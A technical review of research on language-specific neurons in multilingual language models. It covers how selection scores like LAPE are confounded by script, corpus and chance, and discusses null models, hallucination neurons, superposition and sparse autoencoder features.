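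But the method uses neurons only to help choose the wording of the prompt, and does not change them. In Llama 3, it chose English as the bridge language for nine of the 15 pairs. Naming English as the bridge raised accuracy for Arabic to Hebrew from 47.0% to 64.5%, but a prompt can name English without any neuron analysis. The result shows that shared activity can help identify which languages work well together, and does not change Mondal and colleagues' finding about interventions.

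Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, instead try to explain what language neurons do. Like Tang and colleagues, they assume that a model moves text into a shared representation and later back out of it, and they take this representation to be largely English-like. To find the neurons responsible, they take the vector $h$ just before a feed-forward block and measure whether one neuron's contribution $a_j v_j$ brings it closer to a centre $C$:

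$$\mathrm{score}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\Big[\cos\big(h_s + a_{j,s}v_j,\; C\big) - \cos\big(h_s,\; C\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over $n$ sentences, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In the first 20 layers of Llama 3 8B, $C$ is the average vector of English sentences and their translations. In the last 12 layers, $C$ is the average vector for the target language.

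They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of the early group to zero, about 0.2% of the model. Normally, an English sentence and its Japanese translation have more similar vectors in the middle layers than two unrelated sentences do. Afterwards this difference shrank sharply, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. This result does not simply follow from how the neurons were selected, because moving every sentence towards the same centre would make both translations and unrelated sentences more similar, and would not by itself match sentences by meaning.

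These early neurons are not very language-specific. The sets for Dutch and Italian had an overlap (IoU) of 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the late neurons, whose activations also depended more on the language. A score that selects for language-specific activity would therefore find the late neurons, which move text out of the shared space, more easily than the early ones, which move it in. Tezuka and Inoue report that transfer neurons are also critical for reasoning tasks, and suggest that moving text between these spaces is a main function of the language-specific neurons found earlier. Rahmanisa and colleagues' results by layer are consistent with this for output. In Gemma 2 2B, amplifying the neurons of layer 19 out of 26 shifted the language most, and amplifying those of layer 10 shifted it least.

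### Why the same neurons look inert in one study and harmful in another

Deactivating the neurons LAPE identifies lowered GPT-4's ratings of LLaMA-2 70B by more than a point and the XQuAD scores of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo by 20 points. But when Le and Li deactivated LAPE's neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy on multiple-choice tests barely changed. The smaller model's low accuracy in Chinese, not far above guessing, can't fully explain this, because its accuracy had more room to fall in English and deactivating random neurons lowered accuracy more in the same tests.

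The kind of task probably matters more. Mondal and colleagues set the same kind of neurons to zero in the same two models for both XQuAD and XNLI, and XNLI accuracy fell by only 0.9 points on average. XNLI requires one of three labels, whereas XQuAD requires a precise piece of text in the language. In Llama 3.1, most of the neurons LAPE identifies are in the later layers, where they could affect the wording of an answer after the model has processed the question's meaning. If so, tests that only require a choice would not detect most of their effect. This also fits the evidence from Tang and colleagues, who measured text prediction and free-form answers.

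Likelihood and accuracy can also diverge because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest. Suppose a model gives two possible answers log-probabilities of −2 and −3, and an intervention lowers both by 1. Each answer becomes 2.7 times less likely, which would raise perplexity substantially, but the first is still more likely than the second. When Mondal and colleagues set neurons to zero, perplexity clearly rose but XNLI accuracy barely changed. Mean-patching the neurons selected by distribution overlap likewise harmed text prediction far more than accuracy on Belebele and MGSM.

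Studies also use "the mean" for opposite interventions. Mondal and colleagues fix a Chinese neuron at its average on Chinese text, which keeps its general level and removes only its variation between tokens. Mean-patching sets the neuron to its average on other languages, which removes the Chinese level too. For Chinese in Llama 3.1, fixing the neurons at their Chinese average left fewer exact matches (10) than setting them to zero (33). The variation between tokens must therefore matter for this task, which it would not if the neurons only signalled that the text was Chinese.

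However, these averages may have a technical problem. Mondal and colleagues define a neuron as the output of the activation function, but the 10th percentile they report averages about −0.7 in Llama 3.1 and −1.0 in Mistral Nemo. Both models use Swish, which never outputs less than about −0.28. The reported figures look like the sums that go into the function. If the researchers inserted them after it, they gave the neurons values that never occur in normal use, and some of the damage would come from that. This could explain why Mistral Nemo's exact matches fell to zero in all three languages when the neurons selected by the percentile score were fixed at their 10th percentile. Setting neurons to zero avoids this problem, because Swish outputs zero when its input is zero.

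## Language, script or corpus: what the statistics respond to

Deactivating a model's Chinese neurons may harm its Chinese without showing which property of Chinese text activates them. In most corpora, each language has its own vocabulary and subjects, and often its own script. When these properties always occur together in the data, statisticians call them confounded, and a neuron that responds to any of them can be mistaken for a language-specific neuron.

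Suppose a corpus contains Hindi, French, Russian and Chinese texts, and only the Hindi texts are in Devanagari script. The table gives invented activation probabilities for three neurons. One detects Devanagari letters, one detects Hindi in any script, and one responds to common Hindi words written in Devanagari.

| Text | Script neuron | Language neuron | Spelling neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
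| French, Russian or Chinese | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Marathi in Devanagari | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The corpus covers only the first two rows, where the three neurons are identical. Each has a LAPE of 0.72, and if their activations are also equally strong, every other activity score is the same too. More text of the same kind would not tell them apart. That requires adding both romanised Hindi, which uses Latin letters and would separate the language neuron from the other two, and Marathi, which also uses Devanagari and would separate the script neuron. With Marathi in the comparison, the script neuron's LAPE would be 1.09 and LAPE would assign it to both languages, while the other two would have a LAPE of 0.91 and remain Hindi neurons.

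### Romanised text

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how far language-specific neurons depend on script. They used Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, with the same sentences in 11 languages. For the nine languages with non-Latin scripts, a program rewrote the sentences in Latin letters, once with diacritics (such as ā) and once without. The researchers ran LAPE separately on the original and romanised texts, then computed the overlap (IoU) between the two sets of neurons selected for each language. They did the same for sparse autoencoder features.

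The average overlap was about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Sets of equal size would therefore share about 20% and 40% of their neurons, respectively. The paper calls the sets near-disjoint, although two random selections of 1% of a model's neurons would overlap by only about 0.005. Romanised text shared almost no selected neurons with English, so the models did not simply treat it as English. Even the two romanised versions overlapped little with each other.

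In the smaller Llama model, the overlap between neurons rose to about 0.3 in the middle layers, while the overlap between sparse-autoencoder features stayed low throughout. Verma and colleagues therefore argue that the separation is not just a product of the tokenizer, which gives the two scripts different tokens at the input.

Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the selection much less, with an overlap of about 0.60. The overlap was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and the Cyrillic languages. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would hardly shuffle them, but this can't explain the result for Korean or Russian. Sparse-autoencoder features were less stable for several languages in Latin script. The selected neurons therefore depend little on word order. But a shuffled French sentence is still recognisably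 French, so this test can't separate language from script.

The romanisation test is harder to interpret because a neuron's LAPE depends on all the languages being compared, and all nine non-Latin languages changed script together. A neuron that is equally active on Hindi in both scripts could drop out of the selection because romanised Marathi now activates it too. The later intervention tests include English neurons selected only in the native-script run, although the English text was the same in both runs. Spanish, whose text hardly changed either, had a higher overlap than the other languages, so the change in the other languages' text probably explains only part of the drop in overlap. Romanising one language at a time would measure this effect. Testing Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, would avoid the artificial spellings of a transliteration program.

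The study's title attributes the neurons to script, but the comparison included Marathi, which shares Devanagari with Hindi, and Bulgarian, which shares Cyrillic with Russian, so a neuron assigned only to Hindi is not a pure Devanagari detector. If it stops responding when the text is romanised, it resembles the spelling neuron in the table. Some neurons assigned to several languages could still be script detectors.

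A minority of neurons were selected in both scripts. Verma and colleagues used each neuron's average activation to predict properties of the languages, such as family, syntax and sound system. The neurons selected in both scripts usually gave the best predictions, so some of them may resemble the language neuron in the table.

### Do the models understand romanised text?

Low overlap could also mean that a model does not recognise romanised Hindi as Hindi. To check this, Verma and colleagues had the models translate both versions into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures how close a translation's meaning is to that of a reference translation.

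| Language | 1B, native script | 1B, romanised | 8B, native script | 8B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

They conclude that the models understand romanised text but process it separately. This is convincing for Russian, since the larger Llama model translates it nearly as well in Latin letters as in Cyrillic and they report that the separation persists, but not for Japanese, where the score for romanised text is close to zero in the smaller model and low in the larger one. The overlap between scripts also more than doubled from the smaller Llama model to the larger one as translation improved, so an even more capable model might share more neurons between scripts.

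*The Latin Substrate* (2026) cites a study by Karne in which the same sentence in different scripts activated substantially overlapping sparse-autoencoder features. The two findings are compatible because LAPE discards features active in many languages. If a sentence activates 100 features in each script and 80 are the same, all the language-specific ones could still be among the 20 that differ.

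### Interventions on script-dependent neurons

Verma and colleagues also replaced neurons' activations on Hindi text with their mean activations on English text, and vice versa. The table gives the perplexity after the replacement divided by the perplexity before it.

| Text | Neurons selected in | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Native-script run only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
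| English | Both runs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | Native-script run only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Hindi | Both runs | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |

In the Llama models, intervening on random neurons gave perplexity ratios between 0.95 and 1.00. The neurons selected only in the native-script run had the largest effects, but the direction of these effects was inconsistent. For Hindi, the same intervention lowered perplexity by about two thirds in one Llama model and multiplied it by almost eight in the other.

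Verma and colleagues attribute the fall in perplexity to the model switching to English, which it predicts better. This explanation works only if they measured perplexity on the model's own output, because a preference for English makes a fixed Hindi text less likely. The reported changes also imply that the unmodified 1B model had a perplexity of about 2,400 on English, which is strange because a model of this kind would normally score well below 100. These figures are therefore weak evidence about which neurons matter.

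The models' written output is more informative. When the researchers deactivated Hindi neurons that LAPE had selected for both normal and shuffled text, Llama 3.2 1B mixed scripts within words, for instance writing "Lockwood" with its first letter in Devanagari and the rest in Latin. Deactivating random neurons did not cause this, so the selected neurons seem to help the model keep to one script.

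According to the paper's abstract, generation is most sensitive to neurons that are unaffected by changes in surface form. The results for word order mostly support this in the Llama models, but those for script do not. The appendix describes representations not tied to script as "not causally important in generation".

### Japanese neurons in a Persian model

LAPE can select neurons for a language the model has never learned. Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026), in *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, applied it to ParsBERT, a version of BERT trained on about 3.9 billion tokens of Persian. They ran the same 1,000 news and Wikipedia sentences through the model in eight other languages, and counted each coordinate of a layer's output vector as a neuron. Japanese had by far the most language-specific neurons, and Arabic, Hindi and Russian had a few. English, French,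 German and Turkish had none, or "very few or no" neurons according to the appendix.

Those last four are the only languages in the set written in Latin script, and each of the others has a script that no other language in the set uses. LAPE tends to produce this division because it selects neurons with low entropy, and a neuron that responds equally to four languages has a higher entropy than one that responds to a single language.

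The researchers also measured how much information about the language a classifier could extract from the vectors. Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Russian again scored highest, English was in the middle, and French, German and Turkish were lower. They find the low value for Turkish notable because Turkic languages have been in contact with Persian for nearly a thousand years, and suggest that deeper differences in grammar may be responsible. Script is a simpler explanation. Turkish has used the Latin alphabet since the late 1920s, which makes it harder to distinguish from French or German. The vectors still contained some information about the Latin-script languages, so the model may still distinguish them even without selected neurons.

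Basirat and colleagues suggest that Japanese stands out because of its script and because ParsBERT's tokenizer learned its vocabulary from Persian-script text. Such tokenizers substitute an unknown-word marker for any word they can't build from their vocabulary. If this happened to much of the Japanese text, a neuron that responds to the marker would count as Japanese-specific, even though the model never received the original characters. Counting the markers in each language would test this explanation.

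A Japanese neuron in ParsBERT can therefore indicate that a text is unfamiliar or unlike Persian, but it can't encode Japanese that the model never learned. For the same reason, neuron counts are a doubtful measure of a multilingual model's ability in a language. For example, Gurgurov and colleagues found a high count for Tibetan in Llama 3.1, but Tibetan text probably splits into unusual tokens, and neurons that respond to these would raise the count even if the model had learned little Tibetan.

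### Shared words and different topics

Script can't explain why a neuron is active on French but not on Spanish, although accents and frequent words might. Measuring the same neurons on French text with the accents removed would test whether accents are responsible. Related languages also share many spellings, so it is hard to tell whether a neuron active on several of them reflects shared grammar or shared words.

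Rahmanisa and colleagues found that LAPE selects many of the same neurons for Indonesian and Malay, and some of the same neurons for French, Italian and Portuguese. Chinese and Japanese also overlapped, but so did Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which are not closely related. The researchers suggest that these neurons may be more general. They might respond to the short fragments that a tokenizer produces when it splits words from languages with little training data.

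Wikipedias in different languages also differ in topic. Mondal and colleagues shuffled each language's Wikipedia and kept 100 million tokens, which gives a representative sample of that Wikipedia but doesn't match its topics to those of the others. If the French Wikipedia has more articles about French towns, a neuron that responds to these towns will seem somewhat specific to French. Differences between corpora also contributed to the interpretability illusion in BERT.

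*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tried to separate language from cultural content by selecting about 1% of the feed-forward neurons for each. On average, it classed 56.7% of the culture-specific neurons as purely cultural. The other 43% were also selected as language-specific, far more than the 1% expected by chance, so a language neuron may often also respond to cultural content.

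### Parallel texts, second corpora and corpus size

Translations of the same sentences remove most differences in topic. Rahmanisa and colleagues used FLORES-200, a collection of such translations, to select neurons, and amplifying those neurons still changed the output language. Neurons can therefore have this effect even if topic differences played no part in their selection. However, parallel texts differ in script and vocabulary, and they are scarce. The researchers had only about 30,000 words per language.

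Repeating the selection on a second corpus tests whether it depends on the particular texts. Only about 40% of the neurons selected in Llama 3 8B remained after romanisation, whereas Zhang and colleagues found 81% again on a second set of maths problems. The comparison is rough because the models and versions of LAPE differ, but it suggests that changing the script matters more than changing the problem set. Moving from encyclopaedia articles to chat messages would be a harder test than using a second set of maths problems.

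Equal corpus size is also hard to define. Gurgurov and colleagues used 500 megabytes of text per language. In UTF-8, a Devanagari or Tibetan character takes three bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes one, so the Hindi sample had roughly a third as many characters as the English one. Even so, this should be enough text to estimate activation probabilities precisely.

Size may matter more in very small corpora. Rahmanisa and colleagues also used the sentences of the XWinograd test to select neurons, then amplified those neurons on the same sentences. Neither a language's own neurons nor those of similar languages improved accuracy, and the effects showed a less clear pattern. The researchers suggest that XWinograd has too few tokens for LAPE to work well.

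Small samples can make neurons look language-specific by chance. If a neuron is active on 1% of tokens in every language, it has a 37% chance of being inactive throughout a 100-token sample, so with several such samples it could seem to avoid some languages. But LAPE's activity threshold excludes neurons that are so rarely active. For a neuron active on half of all tokens, 1,000 independent tokens are enough to estimate its activation probability to within about 0.03.

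Tokens from the same sentence are not independent, however, and many XWinograd sentences are near copies of each other, so the sample contains less information than the same number of independent tokens would. XWinograd also covers only six languages, while the main selection used 18, and this difference alone changes the LAPE scores. The neurons selected from FLORES-200 hardly improved XWinograd accuracy either, so the lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the selection failed.

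### Script as part of processing a language

A defender of language-specific neurons can reply that processing a language includes processing its script. To answer a question in Hindi, a model usually has to read and write Devanagari, so a neuron that deals with the script helps the model process Hindi.

*RomanLens* (2025) provides some support for this. It examined which tokens each of a model's intermediate layers would produce if it were the last. When the model was about to write in a non-Latin script, romanised forms of the words appeared in the last six or seven layers. The study suggests that romanisation links a shared space of concepts to language-specific output. If so, converting words into the native script is a step in producing the language, and the neurons that do this are relevant to that language.

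This defence works for claims about text in a language's usual script. Even if certain neurons respond only to spelling, researchers can still say that these neurons distinguish Hindi from the other languages in a corpus, that a model predicts Hindi text worse without them, or that amplifying them makes the model answer in Hindi.

The defence does not support the claim that these neurons contain the model's knowledge of Hindi grammar or vocabulary. Llama 3 8B can translate some romanised Hindi, and neurons inactive on romanised text can't be responsible for that. For the same reason, deactivating a model's Hindi neurons may not stop it from understanding Hindi in Latin letters. Verma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model may also process different scripts through different pathways, which could help explain why changing the script of a prompt sometimes changes safety-related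 responses.

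## Chance matches, mixed neurons and groups

Some statistical problems would remain even if a corpus perfectly separated language from script and topic. In a large model, some neurons will match any given concept by chance, and many respond to several concepts. A concept may also depend on a combination of neurons that no score for single neurons can detect.

### Searching through 352,000 neurons

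Suppose a researcher tests every neuron in the smallest LLaMA-2 against a concept and accepts those whose score would occur by chance only 1% of the time. If none of the model's roughly 352,000 neurons were related to the concept, about 3,500 would still pass. This is the multiple comparisons problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% by the number of tests. Each neuron then needs a score that would occur by chance less than three times in 100 million, and the probability that even one unrelated neuron passes is at most 1%.

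With a very large corpus, this correction removes few neurons. If a neuron is active on 50.1% of French tokens and 50.0% of others, and there are 100 million independent tokens of each, the difference is 14 times its standard error. The neuron passes, although its activity is almost useless for telling whether a token is French, so the size of the difference matters as well as its statistical significance.

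LAPE doesn't use significance tests, but it keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, so it selects about 3,500 neurons from any network of this size, even an untrained one. The activity threshold doesn't prevent this because it is also a percentile. By definition, 5% of a network's activation probabilities exceed the 95th percentile, and these belong to at least 5% of its neurons, more than enough to fill the 1%. The number of selected neurons is therefore not evidence that a model has language-specific neurons. Their entropies could be evidence if they are clearly lower than in a suitable comparison.

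### Null models

A null model provides that comparison by showing what scores a method produces when the relationship being tested is absent. The easiest way to build one is to shuffle the labels. A researcher randomly reassigns the language labels among whole texts, recomputes every neuron's score, records the highest, and repeats this many times. A neuron passes at the 1% level if its real score beats the highest shuffled score in at least 99% of the repetitions. This test accounts for the number of neurons without a separate correction.

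The highest-scoring neurons usually owe part of their score to luck, so scoring them again on held-out texts gives a more accurate estimate. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), a brain-imaging study, combines held-out data with a shuffle test. It splits the stimuli into halves, shuffles the responses 1,000 times in each half, and accepts a location in the brain only if it passes at the 5% level in both. If the halves were independent, 0.25% of unrelated locations would pass. Applied to 352,000 unrelated neurons, the same rule would accept 880, compared with 17,600 for a single test at the 5% level.

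However, neither of these safeguards shows that training produced the match. French and Chinese texts use different tokens, so even a network with random weights has neurons that respond more to one than to the other, and they would do so again on new texts. To test for this, researchers need to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that they should do this routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs.

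The paper reproduces this mistake with a BERT whose weights are random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, it tests whether each layer's principal components, which are weighted mixtures of neurons, correlate with the reviewer's opinion. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level, though according to the paper, a correction for multiple tests would probably remove them. Other artefacts survive such a correction because their effects are large compared with guessing, even though they are no larger than in a random network.

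To detect these, the paper computes a score $T$ on the real model and on $B$ randomised copies:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{real}}}{B+1}$$

With 100 copies, the paper tested linear probes on three tasks:

- **Opinion in film reviews.** In every layer of BERT, the probe did much better than guessing. In no layer was it significantly better than the probes on the random copies, although the gap grew towards the last layers.
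- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies. The token vectors already contain much of this information, and it survives random layers.
- **Locations of places.** The copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, kept their trained token vectors and had random weights elsewhere. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end the difference was clearly significant.

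The third design would suit language neurons, because the tokens themselves largely reveal the language. A researcher could count the neurons below a fixed LAPE in the real model and in each random copy. Testing each neuron separately would not work with 100 copies, since the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101, and about 3,500 unrelated neurons would reach it by chance. If a neuron also appears in random copies, its activity still depends on the language, so it isn't a false match, but it isn't evidence of what the model learned.

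### Hallucination neurons

A neuron's match to a concept can be statistically real even if the neuron was an arbitrary choice among similar ones. Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a very small set of neurons, which they called H-neurons, predicts when a language model will give a false answer and influences whether it does. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined this claim in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, and in a medical version of the same model.

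They had each model answer every question ten times and kept only the questions it always or never got right. They then trained a classifier to predict which of the two groups a question belonged to, using the neurons' contributions to their layers' output. The classifier used an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero, and they counted every neuron with a nonzero weight as an H-neuron. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.81 on general trivia (TriviaQA), and eight gave 0.97 on biomedical questions (BioASQ). On NQ-Open, a set of web questions, four neurons gave only 0.63.

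Detection therefore largely held up. To test whether these particular neurons were special, Cavus and colleagues checked whether each one had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set. They also repeated the selection on five resampled versions of the data, and repeated it with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons. The table gives the results for Gemma. The overlap is the IoU between pairs of resampled selections.

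| Questions | H-neurons | Correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resamples | Also selected with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

When several neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. The low figures in the last column are typical of this effect. However, the trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, whereas two random sets of this size would almost never share even one. No neuron was in all three sets.

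The intervention results are weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Setting the H-neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and they say that random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce this. But deactivating random neurons lowered accuracy to 48.2%, more than half of the drop, and the significance test compared deactivation only with no intervention. Switching off neurons that cause false answers should also raise accuracy, not lower it. Accuracy may have fallen because the classifier also kept neurons that indicate correct answers.

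Two of these checks would be easy to add for language neurons. A researcher could run LAPE on resampled texts and count how many unselected neurons correlate strongly with the selected ones. A high count would mean that the selected neurons are only part of a larger group that responds to the language.

### Superposition

The second limit concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence of such polysemantic neurons in both artificial and biological networks, and conclude that single neurons are not a natural way to divide up a network. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons. In a simplified example, four neurons can store six features:

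| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | active | active | | |
| Dates | active | | active | |
| Python code | active | | | active |
| Questions | | active | active | |
| Recipes | | active | | active |
| Names | | | active | active |

When only one feature is present, the active pair of neurons identifies it. But a French text containing a name activates all four neurons, as would a recipe containing a date, so the active neurons alone don't distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. Real networks use graded activations instead of simple pairs, but each neuron can still contribute to many features.

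A neuron with a high score for one concept may also respond to others. In a corpus of encyclopaedia articles with no dates and no code, neuron 1 would be active only on French. Its LAPE would be 0 and its average precision for French would be 1. Deactivating it would harm the model's French but not its other languages, which would seem to confirm the label. Nobody would notice the damage to dates and Python code without testing for it. Labelling more concepts and using more varied text reduce this risk, but no list of concepts is complete.

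### The entropy score on autoencoder features

Another remedy is to apply the statistics to units that are less mixed than neurons. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, computed LAPE for the features of sparse autoencoders. Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoders have about 131,000 features per layer, roughly two million in total. For each token, the autoencoder keeps the 32 highest activations and sets the rest to zero, so an average feature is active on 0.02% of tokens.

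They used 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each of 15 languages and replaced the lowest-1% rule with fixed thresholds:

1. In at least one language, the feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples.
2. The feature belongs to every language in which its activation probability is at least half of its highest one.
3. The feature counts as language-specific if it belongs to exactly one language.

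This rule can return nothing if a model has no such features, which is an advantage over a percentile. It found 540 features, mostly in the middle and late layers. However, these steps don't use the entropy itself, and they can accept features that are not very specific. A feature active on 60% of French tokens and 29% of tokens in each of the other 14 languages would pass, although its entropy is 99% of the maximum.

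Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly in that language, with a larger and more targeted effect than suppressing neurons selected by LAPE. The researchers also used the features to identify a text's language by counting how many of each language's features were active. In Llama, this was slightly less accurate than fastText, a standard language classifier, while counting neurons worked poorly. In the larger Gemma 2 models, both methods did about as well as fastText overall, so features were not always better. The features and neurons were also selected by different rules, which could explain some of the difference between them.

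The features were still mixed. One "Turkish" feature was also active on verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. Descriptions written by a language model predicted where a feature is active with a median accuracy of about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Andrylie and colleagues describe some Korean features as dedicated to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but this description probably fits only the features' strongest activations, a problem that also affects descriptions of neurons. A selected feature must be active in at least 98% of examples, and few of those can be about King Sejong.

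An autoencoder also adds errors. Its features only approximate the layer's output, so the analysis misses any information about language in the remainder. With a limit of 32 active features per token, a feature may be zero only because 32 others had higher activations. The autoencoders for Gemma 2 were trained mainly on English text, which may leave other languages with fewer or coarser features. In their work on script, Verma and colleagues found so few Gemma features for some languages that the overlap estimates were unstable.

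A set of features is not unique either. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an autoencoder finds one sparse way of reconstructing the activations, which does not show that it is the only one or that its features correspond to real concepts. Heap and colleagues found that reconstruction quality, like description scores, often does not distinguish autoencoders fitted to trained transformers from those fitted to random ones. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, those fitted to the trained model did significantly better on most tests with labelled concepts, though their description scores were only slightly higher. One test favoured the random model, but the paper describes that comparison as potentially misleading. A language score based on labels might therefore distinguish trained from random models better than descriptions do, but it would have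 to be run on both to find out.

### Concepts that depend on several neurons

The third limit is that a score computed for one neuron at a time can miss a concept that several neurons represent together. Suppose a concept is present exactly when one of two neurons is active and the other is not, and all four combinations are equally common:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | present |
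| inactive | active | present |
| active | active | absent |
| inactive | inactive | absent |

Neurons 1 and 2 are each active on half of the tokens with the concept and half of those without it. Each has an AUROC of 0.50, a mean difference of 0 and an overlap with the concept of 1/3, all exactly at chance. Yet the two activations together determine whether the concept is present. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses this case as its standard example of synergy, where each variable alone provides 0 bits of information but the pair provides 1 bit.

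Milder forms occur in real nervous systems. In recordings from salamanders and guinea pigs, *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code* found that a cell's activity can be more informative when a particular other cell is silent. Two cells with very similar functions did not show this effect. In sparse autoencoders, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports pairs of features that seem unrelated but are active together on a clear concept. Some other pairs had no describable pattern, even when they were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance. A language model's assessment of whether a joint concept captured what the two features share did not predict how well the concept held up on new text.

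Testing every pair of neurons is impractical for a large model. The smallest LLaMA-2 has about 62 billion pairs, and 620 million unrelated pairs would pass by chance at the 1% level.

Probes can combine neurons without listing every group. A linear probe adds up weighted activations, so it can recover French in the superposition example by requiring both neuron 1 and neuron 2 to be active. Sajjad and colleagues explain that an L2 penalty makes a probe more likely to find such groups than an L1 penalty does. But a linear probe cannot solve the example in which exactly one neuron must be active. Ordinary logistic regression would give both neurons a weight of zero, and no linear rule gets more than three of the four cases right. That example requires a probe that can model interactions between neurons.

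A more flexible probe is also more likely to learn the task itself, though even a linear one can do so. A layer of the smallest LLaMA-2 has about 11,000 neurons, and with fewer texts than neurons, a linear classifier can almost always fit any set of labels, including random ones. Testing on new texts exposes this memorisation, but it doesn't expose a probe that has learned which words are verbs, because the same words appear in the new texts. Control tasks address this by giving each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. If the probe learns these labels as accurately as it learns the real parts of speech, its accuracy shows only that the activations identify the words. Sajjad and colleagues also mention comparing the result with randomly initialised neurons.

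Interventions on groups face the same difficulty, since testing every combination would take far too long. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) suggests that the effect of changing a single neuron is often too small to measure. The study ranked neurons by how much a model's reasoning depended on them, once on each half of the data. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. In 45 of 50 groups, removing all 100 neurons together had a positive effect by the study's measure, although the individual effects always added up to a negative number. Interventions on language neurons usually change hundreds or thousands at once, so their effects can be reliable even if nobody can say what any one neuron contributes.

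### Selective neurons and important neurons

Between 2018 and 2023, several studies of image classifiers tested whether selective neurons matter more than unselective ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a neuron's average activation on its preferred class of images and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all other classes. They then set single neurons to zero. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity and the resulting damage were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

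Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, noted that removing single neurons can be misleading if others do the same job. They instead trained networks with a reward or penalty for selectivity. Reducing selectivity raised one network's accuracy by over 2 percentage points. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. The review *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggested that single-neuron selectivity "may be a red herring".

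Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) later qualified this in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They found that selectivity rises sharply in the first few passes through the training data and then falls in all but the last part of the network. Suppressing selectivity from the start of training harmed learning, but suppressing it after five passes made little difference. Deactivating random neurons always did more damage than deactivating selective ones in the early and middle layers, but selective neurons mattered more in the last part.

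These older results do not contradict the findings on language neurons, because they mostly concern overall accuracy, while studies of language neurons measure the damage to the target language separately. If a neuron matters for only one of 1,000 equally common classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The older results do show that a high selectivity score is not a measure of importance.

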